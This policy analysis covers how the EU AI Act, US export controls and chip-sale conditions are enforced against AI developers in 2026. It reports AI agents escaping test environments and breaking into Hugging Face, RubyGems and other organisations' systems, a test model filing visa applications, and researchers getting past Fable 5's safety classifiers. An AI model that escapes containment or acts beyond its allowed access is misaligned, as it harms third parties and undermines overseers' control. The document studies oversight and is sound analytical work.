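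A provider can refuse to sign the Code without breaching the rules or losing access to the market. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those requests indicated that the Office expected providers either to have signed or to be complying with all three chapters in another way. A provider that refuses to sign may therefore end up doing most of what the Code contains, with more paperwork than a signatory.

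Lighter scrutiny makes sense only if signatories are more likely to comply than other providers. Signing requires little up front, so a careless company might sign to attract less attention. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, listed developers that had lost control of AI agents. The list in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* includes three signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) as well as Meta. This is weak evidence against signatories, because several of the companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and less open companies may have had incidents they did not disclose.

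A better argument for the Code is that it turns broad duties into promises specific enough to check. Signatories agree, for example, to reassess their risks after a serious incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), suggested that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept such promises. It is unclear whether Meta has faced the closer scrutiny that the guidelines describe, because the Commission did not publicly name the companies it first questioned.

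### Enforcement up to December 2026

Incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models gave the Commission an obvious place to start. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

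The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they secured their models, whether they allowed independent evaluation, and how they monitored use after release. It asked other companies for the training summaries they had failed to publish. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding.

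In September, a Commission spokesman publicly warned providers that it was high time to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, but he did not set a deadline or name a penalty. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

By then, the Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages.

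Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

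The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not excluded any general-purpose model from the EU market under the AI Act. It also had not announced a formal evaluation under Article 92, a binding commitment or a fine.

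Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and a rushed decision might not survive an appeal. But the Commission's early conduct affects its credibility. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission in July to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

The Commission's choice of cases will also affect what developers tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted an inquiry partly because they disclosed the summer's hacks. If the Commission fined them for those and did nothing about the unreported RubyGems incident, other developers would have a reason not to disclose theirs. It could avoid this by treating a failure to report as more serious than the incident itself. Developers may also dispute any fine because these incidents took place before the Commission gained the power to impose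 fines on 2 August, although the duties already applied.

### Whether the Act covers models used only inside a company

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face hack found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Whether OpenAI acted lawfully may therefore depend on whether the Act applies to a model it had never released.

The main argument that the Act does not apply rests on its exemption for research, testing and development. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. The definition of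 "putting into service" includes a company's own use, but it refers to AI systems rather than models, and to use in the EU, so a research model running in California might not meet it.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the opposite view and warns companies not to assume that the Act does not apply to AI they keep in house. Several parts of the law support her conclusion.

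The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is plainly acting outside the laboratory, but according to MLex (2026), nobody knows how this limit applies to a test that was supposed to stay contained. The Act's definition of real-world testing seems to be written for planned trials, not accidents.

Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, states that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. By implication, a model used in a process essential to a commercial product could fall under the Act even if no customer ever uses the model. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but do not create duties on their own, so this argument needs support from the articles.

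Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. They are easiest to apply to an internal model that is a version of one already on sale, because the provider is then clearly subject to the Act and the two versions can count as one model. They are harder to apply to an entirely new research model that the company may never release.

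The Commission seems to intend to apply the rules more narrowly in practice. One of its officials, quoted by Punto Informatico, said it would not apply them during testing, but they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

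This position is easier to defend in court than a claim over all internal models, but it deters less. Careless and careful developers would be treated the same until something escaped. Since many careless tests end without an escape, carelessness would rarely be detected, and a fine of 3 per cent of turnover may not be large enough to deter it. The Commission would also have no power over dangerous internal uses that never affect anyone outside, such as using a model to weaken its successor's safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to observe these uses even if the law clearly covered them.

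No court has ruled on the question. If the Commission fines a company over the summer's incidents, an appeal would probably settle at least part of the question.

### The cost of withdrawing a popular model

For models on the market, exclusion could be a much larger threat than a fine. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €50 billion a year, including €10 billion in the EU. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, less than two months of its EU sales. Losing the EU market for a year would cost it far more, even after subtracting the expenses it would save.

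But European businesses and public bodies would share that cost if they had built their work around the model. This happened on a small scale in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that bypass internet blocks.

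OpenAI restored ChatGPT after about four weeks, once it had added clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data. Exclusion therefore changed a developer's conduct quickly, with little disruption to users. But the authority could check for a privacy notice by visiting a website, and it would be much harder to confirm that a company had improved its internal testing. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, and a ban would be more disruptive to companies that have since built AI into their products.

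The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An EU official told AFP, the news agency behind the New Indian Express report, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Such remarks will presumably lead developers to take the threat of exclusion less seriously.

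Another weakness in how the Act defines exclusion is that the Commission withdraws a model, whereas the World Bank debars a company. Pandit noted that a provider could respond by saying it had shut the model down and was using a different one. A developer that replaces its main model every few months loses little when an old one is withdrawn. To have much effect, the Commission would need to act quickly or require changes that also apply to the model's successor.

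Narrower measures would be more credible because they do less harm to users. Pandit suggested restricting a model's access to the internet until the provider had fixed the safety problem. Customers could keep using the model for most tasks, but the provider would lose some valuable features and so have a reason to finish the fix. The Commission could also bar only new customers, though this would not help if existing customers' use of the model was dangerous.

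### Launches that came late or not at all

A developer can also choose to keep a model out of Europe. If many did so, this would suggest that the cost of compliance exceeds the value of access, and European users would lose products even though no developer had broken the rules.

Several companies have withheld or delayed AI products in the EU, but these cases provide little evidence about the duties in Articles 53 and 55. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that handle images from EU companies and developers, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its dispute with regulators at the time mainly concerned the use of personal data for training. Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed competition rules. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU nearly three months later. Apple and OpenAI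 eventually launched in the EU, which suggests that access to the market was worth more to them than the cost of complying.

The clearest delay in 2026 came instead from US export control orders. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but the EU could not test it for months. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Article 92 gives the Commission a legal right to examine a model, but an American company may be unable to give access if its own government forbids the export.

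## The suspension and return of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide within hours. The department lifted its controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and announced no finding that the company had broken a rule. The European Commission moved much more slowly, and by early December it had spent months gathering evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic without withdrawing a model.

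### From launch to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they classify as dangerous. At launch, Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

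Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

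The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

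### How a letter could take effect at once

US agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before imposing it. Export control law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, act more quickly. It can privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

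The department could exclude a product from the market without proving a violation, consulting the public or getting other agencies to agree. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place, according to S&P Global (2026).

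It is less clear that the law covers access to an AI model. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used that power before, according to an export control expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners from every country.

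Using a model over the internet may not be an export. The law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if doing so "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives answers, not the model's weights or source code, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy. But the rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to work out its source code.

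Rozenshtein finds the government's legal case more plausible. Some answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might themselves count as controlled technology. But to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would still have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

Anthropic obeyed the order the same day. A lawsuit might have succeeded eventually, but the company could expect to get its models back sooner by negotiating. It was also preparing to go public, and investors would have worried about an open-ended fight with the government. An order with a doubtful legal basis can therefore put strong pressure on a developer if it takes effect faster than a court can review it.

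### What each side said it knew

The government gave no detailed public reasons for the order. According to The Straits Times, Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Citing this danger does not show that it had increased, and Business Standard reports that the letter contained no basis for the restrictions.

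David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, explained the government's position more fully, saying that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the bypass and that it could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. The company said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, that the bypass was narrow, and that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It also said that no developer could make its safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

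Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail after the company reviewed the Amazon report with the government. Anthropic had found that many weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, a demonstration Anthropic had left out of its first statement. All eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

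Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the government's, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Outsiders without the report have to trust a company that had a strong interest in getting its models back. More than 100 security experts backed Anthropic in an open letter, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026). They wrote that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely good. The letter supports Anthropic's general argument but does not settle what Amazon's researchers found.

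Kessler told Congress that the government had evaluated the risks itself, and that this work was the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the old safeguards required an emergency order. But strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and Anthropic may have chosen the most favourable part of what the researchers said.

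Part of the disagreement is about which evidence matters. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests a government might use. The government could restrict a model only if the model lets an enemy do more than other available models allow, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison is a good answer under the first test but irrelevant under the second. The US government did not say which test it was using.

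The suspension may have had another reason. Hoefer mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern. The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the reported bypass added little to what hackers could already do, but it cannot rule out a reason that officials kept secret.

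### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method in Amazon's report and says it succeeds in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to co-operate more closely with the government. Some of these measures are much easier to check than others.

| Change or promise | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Government testers can measure how well it works, and users notice when it blocks harmless requests | Bypasses that nobody has tried |
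| Early government access to new models and their safeguards | The government knows which models it received | Models that Anthropic decides do not qualify |
| Prompt notice of serious bypasses | The government knows what it was told, and researchers know what they reported to Anthropic | Bypasses that only Anthropic's staff have found |
| Reports of misuse | The government can check that reports arrive | Misuse that Anthropic misses or leaves out |
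| Staff and computing power for joint research | The government can see what it receives | Little |
| A shared scale for the seriousness of bypasses | Anyone can read it once it is published | How Anthropic applies it to unpublished cases |

The classifier was the only item on the list that directly addressed the fault. Government testers could measure its performance before agreeing to the model's return, so they did not have to rely on a promise. Its drawback is that it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

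Anthropic's promise of early access was only partly new, because the company had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch. If that is right, early access did not prevent the June dispute. Anthropic now offers to give officials more early access and to assign its own technical staff to help them.

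The promises about bypasses and misuse depend most on trust. Anthropic said it would notify the government of "significant" cases, but its own staff decide which are significant. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses, which gives the government a possible second source. There is no similar check on misuse that appears only in the company's private records.

Access returned without an official decision on whether Anthropic had done anything wrong. In announcing the return, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. He did not announce a fine or say that the company had been careless. Anthropic fixed the bypass while maintaining that it was minor, so the two sides could agree on next steps without agreeing on what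 had happened.

These were forward-looking conditions, in the terms used for other regimes, but it is unclear how many of them the government required. Anthropic announced its promises on the day the controls ended, and neither it nor Lutnick said which were necessary for the models' return. Another developer in the same position would know that a new classifier and closer co-operation were enough for Anthropic, but not whether less would have been enough.

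The suspension was still costly for Anthropic, whether or not it deserved a penalty. A developer earns much of a new model's revenue in the few months before competitors catch up. If that revenue were spread evenly over four months, 19 days offline would remove about a sixth of it. The loss was probably smaller because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models.

### The voluntary testing programme

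Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government and the developer would choose which partners received the model early.

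The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department could still issue the June letter because it used its existing powers under export law, which the order leaves intact. The voluntary programme was not yet due to exist when Anthropic lost access, because the 60 days had not passed.

In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer can still legally decline to take part, but it has to consider that it might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

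OpenAI may have responded to this pressure without receiving a letter. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, former White House adviser Dean Ball writes that in late June OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He notes that the essay does not represent OpenAI's views. If his account is correct, the threat of exclusion shaped the release of a second model, without any public order that a customer or competitor could challenge.

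### Requirements that developers could not know

Ball argues that the executive order had in practice created a compulsory licensing system, and that nobody knew how to get a licence. He thinks even the administration did not know which safety measures would make it comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos.

Ball doubted that it would find out soon. He wrote that he knew of nobody in the administration with experience building frontier AI. Officials had dismissed a newly hired head of CAISI within days, and the centre's other staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work for much of the period after Mythos appeared. The voluntary programme would use a classified test, so even a good standard might remain secret. He also thought that a standard written in June could be out of date by September.

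This uncertainty weakens the threat of exclusion. Suppose a developer cannot guess what officials will object to, and so thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of losing access however much it spends on safeguards. The threat then makes its business less valuable but gives it no reason to spend more. It may do better to build relationships with officials, release its models to fewer people, or avoid looking for faults that could become evidence against it.

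Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, although Ball had expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company has since released two successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Officials could evidently approve a model after examining it closely. But other developers can't learn what they need to do from one model's approval, especially when the government doesn't explain its decision.

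A government has good reason to act quickly, because it can restore access after a mistake but cannot take back an ability that has already spread. Hoefer thinks this argument is stronger than its critics admit, because proof that a model gives attackers something new may arrive too late. Ball also considers the administration's safety concerns legitimate. Sacks says officials first gave Anthropic a chance to solve the problem without an order, and Bove reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

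Secrecy also has some justification. A public description of the bypass could have helped people use it before Anthropic had a fix. Developers that knew the exact questions in a classified test could train a model to pass it without making the model safer. If officials had learned of the problem from intelligence sources, publishing the evidence might have exposed those sources.

These arguments justify keeping some details secret for a time, but they do not require the government to hide its standard. It could publish the kinds of findings that lead to a restriction and what a developer must show to end one, while keeping the test questions and intelligence secret. CAISI already tests frontier models, but Hoefer notes that no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions. An emergency order could also expire after a few days unless the government gave its evidence to an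 independent reviewer with a security clearance.

Anthropic has begun drafting part of a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposed scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion favours the argument Anthropic made in June, since a bypass that reveals only what other models can already do would get a low score. The government might reasonably want a different scale, but developers could at least plan around a published one.

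### The cost to users and allies

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 before it went offline. Most could switch to an older model, so the disruption was probably greatest for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that even companies with no foreign staff might lose service. The law firm advised clients to identify every program that sent requests to the models, including through other suppliers.

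Companies may also have to prepare for another order. If the government again restricted foreign access and a developer kept serving Americans, its customers might need to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose requests reached the model. That would be difficult for an international company that uses one automated system for work from many offices.

The order took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well as possible attackers. The security experts who wrote to the government argued that this was dangerous because China's models were only months behind the best American ones. Rozenshtein pointed out that the rules could also keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models they needed to fix. The department exempted those researchers on 26 June, two weeks after the order.

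Foreign partners waited longer than American ones for access to Mythos 5. By 30 June, selected US organisations had it again, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to international members of its security programme. Such delays, including the EU's wait to test Mythos, give allied governments a reason to ask for assured access to American models, since nothing they did affected whether they lost access.

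### Rules and court cases since June

Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, although he did not think more regulation necessarily made the country safer. The administration's relations with Anthropic improved over the summer, and by September Lutnick was describing the company as "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). That remark concerns the company's standing with officials, so a developer would learn little from it about whether its own model is acceptable.

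In October, the White House made a broader demand after Anthropic told the government about incidents it had discovered in late September. In one of them, a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website. The department processed none of them. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

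The October demand fills a gap in Anthropic's June promises, which mainly covered people bypassing safeguards or misusing models, not incidents caused by models during the company's own tests. But officials still depend on developers to find and disclose such incidents. Two of the most basic facts about the visa applications, when they were made and which company's model made them, became known only because Anthropic reported them.

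One customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the June order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argues, among other things, that the law does not treat access to a model over the internet as an export. The rulings on the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic involved other statutes and do not settle that question. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge could dismiss the case as moot without deciding whether the order was lawful. The department could then send a similar letter to another developer.

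## Selling advanced chips on conditions about their use

Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that the company controlled. A chipmaker usually can't shut off chips it has sold. Once a foreign buyer has installed them, the US government can't easily see who uses them or for what, and it can't take them back. It can still refuse to license further shipments, so its influence depends on how much buyers want them.

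### Future shipments as a bond

A data centre operator that expects to order new chips every year risks losing that supply if it breaks the seller's conditions, much as a well-paid worker risks being fired for shirking. Rapid progress in chip design strengthens the threat, because a buyer that loses access falls behind its rivals even if its old chips run perfectly. Nvidia's Rubin chips are already two generations ahead of its H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

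Stockpiles and domestic chips both weaken the threat. A buyer with two years of spare chips could work through a two-year ban without interruption, although the spares would cost money and would be out of date by the end. Domestic chips reduce the value of access. In the earlier worked example, one violation saved 2 but carried an expected loss of 12.4 because of the threat of permanent exclusion. If a domestic chip cut the value of access from 10 a year to 3, the expected loss would fall to about 1.6, less than the violation would save.

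The threat of a ban has almost no effect on a buyer that plans to order only once. Burga notes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. If officials ban that company, its owners can start another. To deter them, officials have to trace the chips to someone who wants to keep buying, such as the distributor that supplied the shell company.

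Refusing sales can also weaken later threats to cut off access. Burga warns that broad bans encourage foreign firms to design American parts out of their products, and a customer that has done this has little to fear from losing access.

### Approved data centres

In October 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began offering foreign data centres "validated end user" status, which let them import advanced chips without a separate licence for each order. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required applicants to list their current and potential customers, describe their security and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Their governments also had to give assurances about safe use.

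Every six months, an approved data centre had to report which chips it held, how it was using them and what its customers were doing with them. The bureau could revise, suspend or revoke the data centre's approved status. The reports covered use directly, but the data centre wrote them itself. For a visiting inspector, counting the chips would be far easier than finding out what a customer had trained on them months earlier.

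In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that extended this approach to most of the world. It exempted 18 allies from most of its licensing requirements. Many other countries received a quota equal to about 50,000 high-end chips, which they could double by giving the United States certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Once a country used up its quota, the bureau would refuse further licences.

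Companies could also apply for a status that let them build data centres without using up a country's quota. American and allied companies with the broadest version had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Companies with the narrower version, which covered specific countries, had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the country. But the rule let any firm in a quota country import about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence. Burga expected smugglers to exploit this exception because it had no country-wide limit.

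On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. In November 2026 it formally withdrew the rule and abolished validated status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This episode doesn't show whether the conditions would have worked, but it gives buyers a reason to hesitate before paying for security measures in return for future access, since the next administration may change the terms.

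### Favourable terms for the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with individual countries. In November 2025, it approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions.

The UAE received broader access in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its government agencies and a list of approved companies can import advanced chips without a licence. Other companies in the UAE still need one, but they can apply to join the list. The bureau will consider their ability to comply with its rules and their past record, so a good record can help a company gain licence-free access.

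Two AI companies based in the UAE have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. If they don't, they must apply to keep their approved status. This condition is easy to verify, but a company's nationality is weak evidence of how it uses its chips. Approved buyers must still obey the separate controls on weapons-related and other restricted uses. The bureau also has an export control officer in the UAE to help watch for diversion.

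The United States would have much to lose by excluding the UAE. The rule cites the UAE's military co-operation and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States as reasons for the favourable terms. Officials who discovered a violation would have to weigh those benefits against the value of enforcing the rule.

### The H200 terms for China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing case by case applications for licences to sell H200s and similar chips to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions.

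| Condition | Evidence required | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance stays below set limits | An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | How the buyer uses the chip |
| China and Macau receive no more than half the computing power that US customers received from the same product | The exporter's sales data | Chips that reach China by other routes |
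| Exports do not delay orders from US customers | The exporter's certification and supply data | What the exporter would have produced otherwise |
| No military, weapons or military-intelligence use | The exporter's confirmation and a description of the buyer's customer checks | Use that the buyer hides or does not know about |
| The exporter discloses planned remote users in or from China, Russia and six other places | A list based on information from the buyer | Users who rent through an intermediary |

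If an exporter neither provides the certification nor promises to provide it before shipment, the bureau will presume that it should refuse the licence. The bureau can also disqualify a testing laboratory at any time. Export law separately allows fines and prison sentences for false statements and illegal transfers.

The evidence in the table is stronger on the chip than on its use. The bureau says it will routinely check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But American inspectors cannot enter a Chinese data centre at will, so they depend largely on what the buyer tells the exporter about military use.

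The conditions were tested only briefly. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China had largely refused deliveries before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

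A government that keeps its companies from depending on a foreign supplier protects them from that supplier's threats. Chinese regulators considered limiting such dependence from the start. In December 2025, they discussed letting companies import H200s only if they also bought domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

American computing power is still valuable to Chinese developers. When the United States moved in November to limit their use of chips abroad, Tencent's president said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. So China's refusal of an older chip is poor evidence of how much its companies would give up for the newest ones.

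### Conditions on chips already abroad

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could often avoid the controls by renting advanced chips instead of buying them. The bureau required a licence to export the chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But it had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer without shipping them to China.

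The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting already installed chips to a Chinese company above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

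Exporters must keep records of how data centres check their customers, including who owns them. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything. The bureau can therefore act on missing evidence without first proving a violation.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The bureau is openly using future exports to influence how data centres use the chips they already have. It has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, which may give their governments a reason to investigate shell companies.

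WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal power to regulate computing services, partly because the bureau earlier supported a bill to give it that power. Even if a court ruled against it, the bureau could probably still refuse to license new chips for the data centres concerned.

### What is known about smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the number in 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on reported cases and other indirect evidence.

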